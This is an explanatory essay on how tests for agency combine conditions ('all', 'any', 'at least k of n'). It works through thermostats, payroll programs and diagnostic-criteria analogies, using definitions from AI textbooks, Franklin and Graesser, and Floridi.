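# Conjunctive and Disjunctive Tests for Agency: Do Several Conditions Stop Almost Everything from Counting as an Agent?

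## What a test for agency is, and why it might let in almost everything

In the most general sense, an agent is a system that acts, and agency is the property that makes it one. Almost anyone would call a dog that chases a ball and brings it back an agent, but not a rock lying in the same field. The chase is something the dog does, while a thrown rock's flight only happens to it. Ferrero (2022), in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, starts from this contrast between doings and mere happenings and observes that people rely on it in practice. It would be a mistake to dodge a pursuing dog as if it were a flying ball, because the dog will change course.

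Agency is easy to confuse with consciousness, intelligence and moral responsibility, but it differs from all three. Calling a robot vacuum cleaner an agent does not imply that it feels anything. A dung beetle can act without acting intelligently. It plugs its nest with a ball of dung, and if someone takes the ball away on the journey, it carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest with nothing. A dog that chases something also acts, but nobody can ask it to justify the chase or hold it to account afterwards.

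A household thermostat falls somewhere between the dog and the rock. It measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near that target. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists thermostats as agents, along with worms, dogs, airplanes, companies and countries. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a thermostat falls short of the minimum for being an agent, because it compares the current temperature with its setting but never appraises the significance of what it senses.

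Some people need to decide what counts as an agent. Biologists want to know where agency begins among living things, but *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) finds no consensus on the threshold at which a self-organizing or goal-directed system becomes an agent. Lawmakers have to say which systems a rule covers. The EU's AI Act gives "agent" no legal definition, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in 2026 that would set up a federal framework for AI agents that deal with consumers, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Lawmakers have no agreed definition to borrow: *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026) cites an OECD report from February 2026 that identified around ten, and *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026), which compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry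 frameworks, reports technical inaccuracies throughout. The answer also matters to people asking whether a system deserves moral consideration or could bear moral blame.

### Conditions, and the rule that combines them

A test for agency is a set of conditions and a rule for combining them to decide whether something is an agent. The extension of "agent" is the set of things that count as agents, and it can differ from test to test. Two people can agree on every fact about thermostats but disagree about whether thermostats are agents, because they use different tests.

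A condition is necessary if nothing qualifies without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient, since cats are mammals too. Being a poodle is sufficient but not necessary, since there are other breeds. Writers on agency often offer only one kind of condition. For example, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that an agent's rules for transforming incoming information must change as a result of its earlier activity. Under this condition, a system with fixed rules is not an agent, but a system with changing rules may or may not be one.

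A system passes a conjunctive test if and only if it meets every condition. For example, a test might require an agent to have a goal, act on its environment *and* adapt. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) requires an agent to have a specification of its goal, a component that works out courses of action while the system runs, a memory that persists between interactions, and an interface through which it observes and acts. Foster calls this definition "deliberately restrictive". A robot that follows a predefined trajectory fails it because engineers chose the robot's course of action beforehand.

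A system passes a disjunctive test if it meets any one of its conditions. Under such a test, an agent might be anything that has a goal *or* acts on its environment *or* adapts. Kagan and colleagues use this form to summarize how the literature uses the word, writing that a system is generally thought to have agency insofar as it has "one or more" of a list of features, including goal-directedness, independence in acting toward goals, and an ability to model its own activity.

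Tests in actual use can mix the two rules. The US E-SIGN Act, a 2000 law on electronic signatures, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or similar automated tool that works independently "to initiate an action or respond to electronic records". The "or" is disjunctive, so a program that only answers incoming messages can qualify. In either case, the program must also operate at least partly without a person reviewing what it does at the time. Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) judges the wording broad enough to cover modern AI agents. It also seems to cover a script that confirms orders overnight.

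### The definition that covers every program

The best-known definition of an agent in artificial intelligence comes from Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents*. By this definition, something is an agent if it "can be viewed as" using sensors to perceive its environment and effectors to act on it. A human has eyes and ears as sensors and hands and legs as effectors, while a robot has cameras and motors. For a software agent, strings of bits serve as both.

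Two conditions joined by "and" make this a conjunctive test, yet it excludes remarkably little. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, traced the trouble to the three words that carry the definition: environment, sensing and acting. A payroll program, which they use as a stock example of something that ought not to be an agent, shows how the argument runs:

1. The program reads a file of hours worked. Call the receiving of input "sensing", and the program senses.
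2. It calculates wages and prints pay slips. Call the production of output "acting", and the program acts.
3. Call whatever supplies the input and receives the output the program's "environment". The program now senses its environment and acts on it.

The payroll program meets both conditions, and so does any other program that takes input and produces output. Franklin and Graesser conclude that anyone who wants a useful contrast between agents and programs must restrict at least some of the three notions of environment, sensing and acting. They also note that the words "can be viewed as" make the test easier to pass, because a system can pass even if it doesn't sense and act in its actual environment, as long as it would count as doing so in some other one.

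Russell and Norvig offer similar examples themselves. They describe the square-root function of a pocket calculator as "a very simple agent" whose percepts, the things it takes in, are keystrokes and whose action is to display a number. They even allow that one can think of a clock as an agent, calling it a degenerate case with an empty sequence of percepts. A strict reader of their definition would say that the clock fails the first condition because it perceives nothing.

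*Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines an agent even more broadly, as something that acts in an environment, and its examples include the wind, gravity and a lamp. The textbook then separates purposive agents, which prefer some states of the world to others, from the rest, which it groups together as "nature". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* notes that if entities act on each other whenever they enter into causal relations, agency is "virtually everywhere". By that standard, the rock is an agent when it breaks a window. Ferrero gives the examples of the sun causing sunburn and vinegar curdling milk, both of which "make things happen", and doubts that any quick definition of agency can avoid being either uninformative or too broad.

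Russell and Norvig cautioned that they offered their notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", and not as a way to sort everything that exists into agents and other things. One can regard the clock as an inanimate object or as a simple agent. A later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, keeps the caveat but uses a hand-held calculator as the example. One could view the calculator as choosing to display "4" after the keystrokes for two plus two, but the analysis "would hardly aid our understanding". The discussion is about whether it is useful to treat the calculator as an agent, rather than whether it is one.

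That is a reasonable position for people who build systems, and the stated aim was to design agents that act well. It is less help to a judge or a biologist who needs to decide whether something is an agent. The difficult part becomes deciding when the analysis is useful, which the definition doesn't cover. There is a hint in the later edition, which says that artificial intelligence deals with artifacts that have significant computational resources and face nontrivial decisions. Those two conditions seem to do more than the definition to separate agents from other things, but neither is part of it.

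### Two complaints against a broad test

Critics of broad tests raise two different objections that are easy to confuse. One is over-attribution, which means counting something as an agent when it is not one. The other is emptiness, which means that so many things pass the test that calling something an agent gives no information about it.

Wooldridge and Jennings, in their 1994 survey *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, object that defining an agent as anything that acts autonomously and rationally lets in too much. If "autonomously" means without direct intervention and "rationally" means so as to do well by some measure of performance, a transistor, essentially an electronic switch, consistently fits the definition. This objection is only as strong as the conviction that a transistor is not an agent, and people hold that conviction to different degrees. Chai and Railton (2025),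 in *Agency in Humans and AI*, attribute a minimal dimension of agency to nerve cells and motion-sensitive light switches, but add that we do not think of them as having much. Someone who sees switches that way would regard the transistor as a minimal agent rather than a counterexample to the definition.

A test for agency can let in almost everything even if nobody believes that almost everything is an agent. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) quotes and discusses an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. He wrote that it is coherent to treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to, and to treat flicking the switch as our way of telling it what we want. Nothing the switch does will contradict this description. Shoham objected that the description "does not buy us anything", because we understand the mechanism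 well enough to have a simpler account. Wooldridge and Jennings feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term unless people discussed what it meant.

If ninety-nine systems in every hundred pass a test, learning that a particular system passes rules out only one possibility in a hundred, and if they all pass, it rules out nothing. López-Díaz and Gershenson note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. In their view, if observers may ascribe agency wherever they can identify a preferred state, the word no longer distinguishes a standard that an organism generates for itself from a function that a user has imposed on a device.

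Franklin and Graesser show that a test for agency can be empty without over-attributing agency. They accept that a thermostat passes their own, narrower definition of an agent, yet they still call the resulting class of agents "too large to be useful as is". The reverse is also possible. A test that passed thermostats but excluded rocks, hurricanes and payroll programs might be wrong about thermostats, but we would still learn a good deal about whatever passed it.

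The remedies therefore differ. Correcting over-attribution means excluding the particular things that do not belong, which may be few. Correcting emptiness means excluding a great many things, and how many depends on what the test is meant to sort. A test that every program passes is useless to an engineer who wants to know which programs are agents, though it might still separate programs from rocks. Researchers who work with language models seem to have run into this problem. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) remark that a thermostat would qualify under the traditional definition and that their field now uses the word more narrowly.

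### What agency is, and what is only a sign of it

A condition in a test for agency can state what agency consists in, or it can describe something that usually accompanies agency and so counts as evidence for it. Wet streets, for example, are evidence of rain but not part of what rain is.

Purposeful-looking movement is the obvious sign of agency, but it misleads in both directions. People tend to explain even the interactions of animated objects on a screen by beliefs, desires and intentions, although the objects are not agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this finding to work by the psychologists Heider and Simmel in 1944. Kagan and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which someone has a capacity that the outcome does not show, with the example of the best poker player at the table losing because of bad cards. They warn that if we infer agency from outward behaviour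 alone, behaviour becomes the working definition, and a good enough imitation will count as an agent.

Chai and Railton compare a sponge larva with a grain of sand. The larva swims toward light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place on a reef to anchor itself. A current may toss the sand along a similar path, so the visible evidence could be much the same in both cases. Chai and Railton still see little reason to deny the larva some claim to being an agent, because the best explanation of its movement is that it uses outside information and its own resources to get something done, and no such explanation fits the sand.

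Not every philosopher accepts the division between defining conditions and evidence. On the view associated with Daniel Dennett, it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs, desires and agency to a system when doing so yields successful predictions, and there is no further question of whether the system really has them. Ferrero leaves open whether patterns of observable behaviour are enough to make a system goal-directed, or whether it must also have some internal representation of its goal.

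For anyone who does accept the division, a list of several conditions works differently depending on whether it gives signs of agency or defines it. Signs add up, so a system that shows five out of six may still be a convincing case, and the missing sign only lowers our confidence somewhat. Under a conjunctive definition, a system that fails one condition is not an agent, however well it does on the other five. Visible movement is therefore a sensible item on a checklist of signs, but if a conjunctive definition required it, a dog would stop being an agent whenever it fell asleep.

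## How "all of these", "any of these" and "at least k of these" change what passes

Conjunctive and disjunctive tests are both monotonic, meaning that adding conditions can change the set of things that pass in only one direction. Adding a condition to a conjunctive test either shrinks that set or leaves it unchanged, because anything that passes the longer test would also have passed the shorter one. A disjunctive test with an added condition still passes everything it passed before, along with anything that meets only the new condition.

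Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used both rules to choose which AI products to document in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. A product had to meet all four of their conditions for agency: autonomy, the pursuit of complex goals, direct interaction with its environment, and generality across tasks. It also had to meet all three conditions for practicality, but only one of three conditions for impact, such as having a developer worth at least a billion dollars. They began with 95 candidates and ended with 30 entries. Adding a fifth condition for agency could not have increased the number of entries, and adding a fourth way to show impact could not have reduced it. A product left out of the Index may still meet their conditions for agency, since the practicality conditions exclude agents that only write code.

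Adding one required condition to a test can greatly reduce how many people pass it. A diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) requires, among other things, that several symptoms appeared before age 12. Szymaniak, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking down the attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder construct to build a valid diagnosis*, cite a meta-analysis that put the worldwide prevalence among adults at 2.58% when the diagnosis strictly required early onset and 6.76% when it did not. Because these are pooled estimates rather than results from diagnosing one group of people both ways, they show only roughly how much the condition excludes.

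A system fails a conjunctive test for agency if it fails any one condition, so the corresponding test for non-agency is disjunctive. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not A, or not B". *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) uses a conjunctive test with four conditions, taken largely from earlier work by Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adjust what it does in pursuit of that goal.

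The equivalence affects what each side of an argument has to prove. If an agent must meet all four of those conditions, a sceptic can show that a thermostat is not an agent by finding one it fails, while someone who thinks it is an agent has to establish all four. Under a disjunctive test, the sceptic has to show that the thermostat fails every condition, and the other side has to establish only one.

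### At least k of n

A k-of-n test lies between these extremes. A system passes if it meets at least k of the n conditions, whichever ones they are. The test is conjunctive if k equals n and disjunctive if k is 1. Raising k never lets more systems pass. Adding a condition without raising k never excludes a system that already passed, and it may admit others by giving them another way to reach k.

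Psychiatrists have used tests of this kind for decades. In 1957 a group including a doctor named Cassidy published criteria for depression that required at least one statement of mood change from the patient and any six of ten symptoms, including insomnia, poor appetite and loss of concentration. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of the influential diagnostic criteria that grew out of this work, recounts that a researcher later tracked Cassidy down in retirement and asked why the threshold was six, and Cassidy replied that it "sounded about right."

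Later thresholds are not always better justified. The current ADHD criteria require six of nine symptoms of inattention, or six of nine of hyperactivity and impulsivity, but only five from the age of 17. Szymaniak and colleagues call these numbers arbitrary and say that no systematic research supports the change with age. Anyone who proposed that an agent must meet, say, four of six conditions would need a reason for choosing four beyond the logic of the test.

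It is possible to count how many different ways there are to pass. *The definition and measurement of heterogeneity* gives the formula for a diagnosis that requires at least k of n symptoms:

$$S(n,k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}$$

Each term is the number of ways to have exactly j symptoms, and the sum runs from the minimum k up to the full list. A diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder requires at least three of six symptoms, which allows 42 combinations. Borderline personality disorder requires at least five of nine, which allows 256.

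The same counting works for three conditions for agency, such as having a goal, acting on the environment and adapting. A system either meets or fails each one, which gives eight possible patterns. One pattern passes "all", four pass "at least two" and seven pass "any". If half of all candidates meet each condition and the conditions are statistically independent, the eight patterns are equally common, so 12.5% of candidates pass "all", 50% pass "at least two" and 87.5% pass "any".

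If the same half of the candidates met all three conditions, though, 50% would pass under every rule. Strictness also depends on how demanding each condition is, so a test with more conditions is not necessarily stricter. If 95% of candidates meet each of ten independent conditions, about 60% will pass a test that requires all ten, while a test with a single condition that 10% of candidates meet will pass only that 10%.

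### Conditions that exclude nothing

Adding a condition to a conjunctive test doesn't always exclude more systems, sometimes because meeting one condition already guarantees meeting another. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) defines "functional agency" by three conditions. The system must generate actions toward an objective, using information from its environment. It must have an outcome model, which represents how its actions relate to what happens. And it must adapt its behaviour "in response to changes in the outcome model" to maintain or improve its performance. Any system that meets the third condition therefore also meets the second.

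A system cannot respond to changes in an outcome model that it doesn't have. Anything that meets the adaptation condition therefore meets the outcome-model condition too, so removing the outcome-model condition from the list wouldn't change what passes. It may still be worth keeping, because if a system fails to adapt because it has no outcome model, a list that names both conditions makes it easier to say what is wrong.

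Conditions can also differ in meaning but always occur together. Philosophers often use the example of hearts and kidneys, assuming that every animal with one has the other. Requiring both then excludes no animal that has either. Two conditions in the AI Agent Index come close to this. Staufer and colleagues judge whether a product pursues complex goals partly by whether it can reliably make at least three autonomous tool calls, that is, use outside software three times without being told each step. They judge its interaction with the environment by whether it can choose tools and has write access to a computer. A product that passes on goals will usually be able to choose tools, so the environmental condition mainly adds write access.

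When two conditions only happen to occur together, a new kind of candidate can meet one without the other. For example, an engineer could build a pump for blood without building kidneys. Similarly, a condition that was redundant in a test of animal agency might exclude many candidates once they include software. But if one condition entails another, as adapting an outcome model entails having one, no new candidate can meet the first without the second.

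A condition also excludes nothing if every candidate meets it. Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs can be described as if it had a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the "goal" of doing so, and a rock has the "goal" of rolling down a hill. They connect this with a result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer a system's goals from its behaviour. If a reward function, which scores outcomes, gives every outcome a zero, then no action is better than any other and any behaviour is optimal. If that is enough for having a goal, then adding "has a goal" to a conjunctive test excludes nothing.

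Whether a condition is idle in this sense depends on what is being sorted. "Takes input" excludes nothing from a collection of working programs, but it might exclude something from a collection of programs and photographs. The surest way to find out is to remove the condition and see whether any verdicts change. Samuel Guze and colleagues at Washington University did this with criteria for alcoholism that they had used in a study of criminals. They reviewed the 96 people who had received the diagnosis and found that leaving out the items about how often and how much a person drank didn't affect the diagnosis. Those items were also hard to verify, so the researchers dropped them.

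Some conditions have almost no effect on what passes. *Mental Illness Diagnostic Criteria Can Be Simplified With Higher Symptom Prevalence*, a simulation study, notes that some of the listed symptoms of major depressive and manic episodes affect the diagnosis so little that they are not significantly associated with it.

### Conditions with an "or" inside them

A test that looks conjunctive can have a disjunction inside one of its conditions. Miehling and colleagues, for example, recognize contextual, parametric and reflective adaptation. In contextual adaptation, a system changes its behaviour to suit its circumstances or what happened earlier in an interaction. In parametric adaptation, it updates the rule that connects situations to actions, as when a robotic gripper adjusts its grasp after failures. In reflective adaptation, it reasons about how to change that rule, and their example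 is people who abandon trial and error for a different strategy.

Adaptation looks like a single requirement on the list, but a system that meets the other conditions passes if it adapts by context, by learning or by reflection. If each form of adaptation were an independent property that half of all candidates had, 87.5% would have at least one. If the test also included two more independent conditions, each met by half of candidates, about 22% would pass. That compares with 12.5% if the test required one particular form of adaptation and about 3% if it required all three.

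Miehling and colleagues rank three forms of adaptation, from contextual at the bottom to reflective at the top. If every system capable of a higher form is also capable of contextual adaptation, then an "any of these" test passes the same systems as a test for contextual adaptation alone. The two higher forms would still matter for judging how much agency a system has, which is how Miehling and colleagues mainly use the ranking.

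A k-of-n test can be met in many more ways when a single condition includes alternatives, as the diagnosis of depression shows. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms for major depressive disorder, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. Counting only the nine headings gives 227 qualifying combinations. But one heading covers insomnia and sleeping too much, another covers gaining and losing weight or appetite, and a third covers agitation and slowing down. *Depression sum-scores don't add up* estimates that counting these variations separately raises the number of combinations to roughly 1,000. *Methods for quantifying the heterogeneity of psychopathology* reports 1,030 different symptom profiles in one sample of 3,703 outpatients.

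Two people with the diagnosis may have no symptom in common, even though any two selections of five items from a list of nine must overlap in at least one. The shared item can be "sleep problems", with one person unable to sleep and the other unable to stay awake. In general, any two things that pass a k-of-n test share at least 2k − n conditions, when that number is positive. An agency test that required two of three conditions would therefore guarantee that any two agents shared at least one, but if that condition was "adapts", they might adapt in entirely different ways. Under a purely disjunctive test, two agents need not share any condition. Some philosophers accept this because they take agency to be a cluster concept, whose instances need not all have any single feature in common.

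A condition can also contain a hidden "and". *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) lists three minimum requirements for an AI agent: it must have an active and measurable impact on its environment, behave in a goal-directed way and keep an awareness of its state between interactions. But to count as goal-directed, a system must have goals that adapt to the environment *and* pursue them through multi-step planning *and* carry out its plans. Splitting that requirement into its three parts would give the test five conditions, and it would pass exactly the same systems.

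Rewriting a conjunctive test in this way doesn't change what passes, but rewriting a k-of-n test can. Cassidy's ten symptoms of depression listed poor appetite and weight loss separately, so a patient who had both was two symptoms closer to the threshold of six. When John Feighner and colleagues revised the criteria, they merged the pair into one item because they had come to see them as "two sides of the same coin", and the same patient then scored one point instead of two. Someone who builds a k-of-n test for agency has to decide whether, for example, remembering and learning are one condition or two, and that decision could determine whether a particular program counts as an agent.

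### When the conditions are evidence and can mislead

The percentages so far measure how many candidates pass, not how many are misclassified. A test can misclassify candidates if its conditions are signs of agency rather than a definition of it, because an agent might lack one of the signs or a non-agent might show one.

Doctors face the same problem when they combine tests for a disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes two simple rules. The disjunctive rule, "believe the positive", gives a positive diagnosis if either test is positive. The conjunctive rule, "believe the negative", gives one only if both tests are positive. With more than two tests, other rules are possible, such as a majority rule. Doctors judge the combination by its sensitivity, which is the share of people with the disease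 who test positive, and its specificity, which is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

Suppose that 90% of agents and 20% of non-agents pass each of three conditions, and that the conditions' errors are independent. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An agent passes all three conditions with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. A non-agent passes all three with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so the conjunctive test correctly rejects 99.2% of non-agents. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* uses the same multiplication for pairs of medical tests.

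The "any" rule misses an agent only if all three conditions miss it, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so it detects 99.9% of agents. It rejects a non-agent only if all three conditions reject it, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. For "at least two", the probability of passing is the probability that all three conditions give a positive result plus the probability that exactly two do. The last column of the table applies the three rules to 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are agents, another invented number.

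| Rule | Agents detected | Non-agents cleared | What passes, out of 100 agents and 900 non-agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 72.9% | 99.2% | about 73 agents and 7 non-agents |
| At least two | 97.2% | 89.6% | about 97 agents and 94 non-agents |
| Any | 99.9% | 51.2% | about 100 agents and 439 non-agents |

"At least two" does better than any single condition on both counts, because one mistaken condition can no longer decide the result alone. Still, about half of what it passes in this example is not an agent, because non-agents far outnumber agents. Under "any", fewer than one in five of the things that pass are agents, while under "all" more than nine in ten are. Fanshawe and colleagues report the same tendency in medicine, where accepting either of two positive results usually makes a positive diagnosis less reliable and a negative one more reliable, and requiring both does the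 opposite. Which rule is better depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

The gains from combining conditions depend heavily on whether their errors are independent. Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate this with a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first test detected nine of the ten cancers. If the two tests' errors had been independent, accepting a positive result from either would have raised the expected detection rate from 90% to 99%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the results, the rate would have been 94.5%, and with 0.75, 92.2%. In the actual data, the second test missed the same patient as the first, so accepting either positive added 48 false alarms without detecting any more cancers. Ten cancers are too few to establish the true detection rate.

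Correlation has similar effects on the example about agency. As the conditions make more of their mistakes on the same systems, "all" detects more agents but clears fewer non-agents, and "any" does the reverse. If the mistakes coincided completely, all three rules would detect 90% of agents and clear 80% of non-agents, the same as one condition alone. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives limits for two tests that hold regardless of correlation, and the same reasoning extends to three. In this example, "all" always detects at least 70% of agents, because the three conditions miss at most 10% each, and "any" always clears at least 40% of non-agents.

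When people judge agency by behaviour, their errors are probably correlated. Someone misled by animated objects on a screen, as in Heider and Simmel's work, will probably conclude that one of them has a goal, acts and adapts. All three conclusions come from the same mistaken impression, so meeting three conditions on a checklist may be little better evidence of agency than meeting one.

### Who decides what a mistake is?

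Fanshawe and colleagues could count missed cancers because hospital records showed who had cancer, independently of the stool test. Researchers call such a source a reference standard. It need not be perfect, but *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns that ignoring its flaws can make a new test look better or worse than it is. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for the possibility that the records missed some cancers, their estimate of a single stool test's sensitivity fell from 90% to about 82%, although the lower figure partly reflects their assumptions about the records.

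Agency has no equivalent of those records. To measure how many agents a test misses, someone would need a list of real agents, and people who disagree about the test will usually disagree about the list. AI research doesn't even have an agreed definition on which to base one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that researchers may apply the word to a system that uses tools, one that independently pursues an objective over several steps, or one that adapts over time. These researchers would disagree about whether a test that excluded the tool-using system had made an error.

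Abel and colleagues make the stronger claim that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame. The frame specifies where the system's boundary lies, which causal variables to consider, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Two people who choose different frames can reach opposite verdicts on the same thermostat without either making a factual mistake. If they agreed on a frame, they could check how often a quick test gave a different verdict from a careful examination, but that error rate would apply only to that frame.

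Psychiatry is in a better position than this, but by less than one might expect. *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept*, which is about bipolar disorder, explains that the gold standard for showing that a diagnosis picks out something real would be to know the disorder's cause, as doctors do for neurosyphilis. For most psychiatric diagnoses, the cause is unknown. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* recalls that Thomas Insel, as director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, complained that DSM diagnoses rest on "a consensus about clusters of clinical symptoms" and not on any laboratory measure.

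Psychiatrists instead use external validators, facts that are not part of a diagnosis but should go along with it if it is sound. These include the course of the illness, whether it runs in families and how it responds to treatment. The early criteria for alcoholism did fairly well by this measure. People who met them were more likely to have a family history of alcoholism, and 74% received the same diagnosis when researchers interviewed them again eight or nine years later.

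A comparable validator for agency is hard to find. Checking whether the systems that pass a test also get around an unexpected obstacle is close to checking for adaptation, which is already a condition in many of the tests. A validator that repeats one of the conditions will favour the tests that include it.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews many methods for evaluating tests without a reference standard. One of these, latent class modelling, treats each patient's true disease status as a hidden variable and estimates it from how several tests agree. Fanshawe and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that three test results per person can be enough. Three conditions for agency would seem to meet that requirement, but the method also assumes that there is a hidden fact about whether something is an agent, which anyone who follows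 Dennett would deny. And if all three conditions respond to the same misleading appearance, their agreement will make them look accurate in a model that assumes independent errors.

We can still check a test against cases that almost nobody disputes. If it rejects dogs or accepts rocks, something is wrong with it. But getting these easy cases right doesn't show how often the test is wrong about cases like thermostats, for which different tests give different results.

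## The thermostat under two lists of conditions

A thermostat satisfies Franklin and Graesser's six-clause definition of an agent but fails a test with only three conditions, which Floridi and Sanders (2004) proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*.

Both verdicts depend on how a thermostat works. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a simple thermostat that turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. If someone sets it to 20 degrees, the heating comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. At exactly 20, the heating is on if the room was last too cold and off if it was last too hot. The gap keeps the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. In many older thermostats, a strip made of two metals bends as it warms, because one metal expands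 more than the other, and the bending breaks an electrical contact. An electronic thermostat follows the same rule with different parts.

### Six clauses, two of which exclude a payroll program

Franklin and Graesser started from what they took to be clear cases of agents: people, most other animals, some mobile robots, software agents, and the artificial creatures in computer simulations. They asked what these have in common and stated the answer in one sentence. The table splits that sentence into six clauses and applies each to a thermostat and to their payroll program.

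| Clause | Thermostat | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of an environment | Yes, the room it heats | Arguably, the office it runs in |
| It senses that environment | Yes, the temperature | Arguably, by reading the hours worked |
| It acts on that environment | Yes, by switching the heating | Arguably, by printing pay slips |
| It does so over time | Yes, it runs continuously | No, it runs once and stops |
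| It pursues its own agenda | Yes, if a goal from a designer counts | Yes, on the same reading |
| Its actions affect what it senses later | Yes, the heat reaches its sensor | No, not normally |

An agenda of its own is the one condition the thermostat may not meet, because a person sets the dial. But Franklin and Graesser explain that an agenda can consist either of evolved drives, as in animals, or of goals that another agent designed in, as in software. Requiring an agent to choose its own goals would exclude the thermostat, but it would also exclude programs that Franklin and Graesser clearly wanted to include, such as Sumpy, which moves through a computer's file system, compressing files and making backups.

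A second difficulty is deciding where the thermostat ends. According to the same explanation, an agent needs nobody else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. A thermostat takes its own readings, but its output signal does nothing unless a furnace responds. The obvious solution is to treat the thermostat and the furnace as one system, but then the agent is no longer just the device on the wall.

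Whether something counts as an agent also depends on its surroundings. Franklin and Graesser say that a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in an environment without light. By the same reasoning, a thermostat stops being an agent if somebody cuts its wires, because it still senses the temperature but can no longer affect it.

The payroll program fails because its output would not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. Franklin and Graesser expect one or both of these failures to exclude most ordinary programs. In their view, a spell checker that a writer runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as the writer types might well be. Their definition therefore separates some programs from others, which a definition based only on sensing and acting could not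 do.

The clause about acting over time is easier to satisfy than the other. Discussing a definition from IBM, Franklin and Graesser ask what to make of a payroll program that started itself on a certain day of each month. Such a program would come closer to acting over time, but its pay slips still wouldn't change the hours that employees report.

The clause about later sensing also makes some of the others redundant. A system can affect what it senses later only if it senses, acts and lasts until then. "Over time" therefore adds a condition only because Franklin and Graesser use it to mean that an agent acts continually over some period.

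Many other simple devices contain the same loop. In a toilet cistern, a float rises with the water and closes a valve when the tank is full, which stops the water and so the float. A refrigerator switches its compressor on and off much as a thermostat switches the heating. If the thermostat counts as an agent, these seem to as well, which helps explain why Franklin and Graesser thought the class too large to be useful as it stood. They added conditions for particular purposes to define narrower classes, such as learning agents or mobile agents, which can move from one computer to another. McCarthy's thermostat would be an agent but not a learning agent.

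### Three conditions, one of which excludes the thermostat

Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, reworks the argument of the 2004 paper and explains the need for its conditions. Suppose that an agent is anything that produces an effect on its environment. There is then no difference between an earthquake and a woman called Alice, and he thinks that earthquakes can hardly count as agents. He therefore adds three conditions:

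- **Interactivity:** the system and its environment can act on each other.
- **Autonomy:** the system can change its state without this being a direct response to interaction.
- **Adaptability:** the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An observer has to apply these conditions at a stated level of abstraction, meaning a choice of which features of the system to consider. For his table of examples, Floridi chooses the features an ordinary video camera would show in about 30 seconds.

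| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No |
| Pendulum | No | Yes | No |
| Postbox or mill | Yes | No | No |
| Solar system | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Juggernaut, a huge vehicle that crushes whatever is in its path | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only Alice passes. Floridi puts a question mark for the one remaining combination, something adaptable but neither interactive nor autonomous, because he finds it hard to conceive of.

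The thermostat fails only on autonomy. Floridi doesn't give the reason, but it follows from his definition, because the thermostat switches the heating only when the temperature of the room changes. A pendulum counts as autonomous because it keeps moving without any prompting. Autonomy in this sense is a much weaker property than the word suggests, and it is easy to add. Many household thermostats have a timer that lowers the setting at night. Unless the observer treats the clock as an input, such a thermostat changes its state unprompted. The table already lists thermostats as interactive and adaptable, so one with a timer would meet all three conditions. It would be odd if adding a timer were enough to turn a device into an agent.

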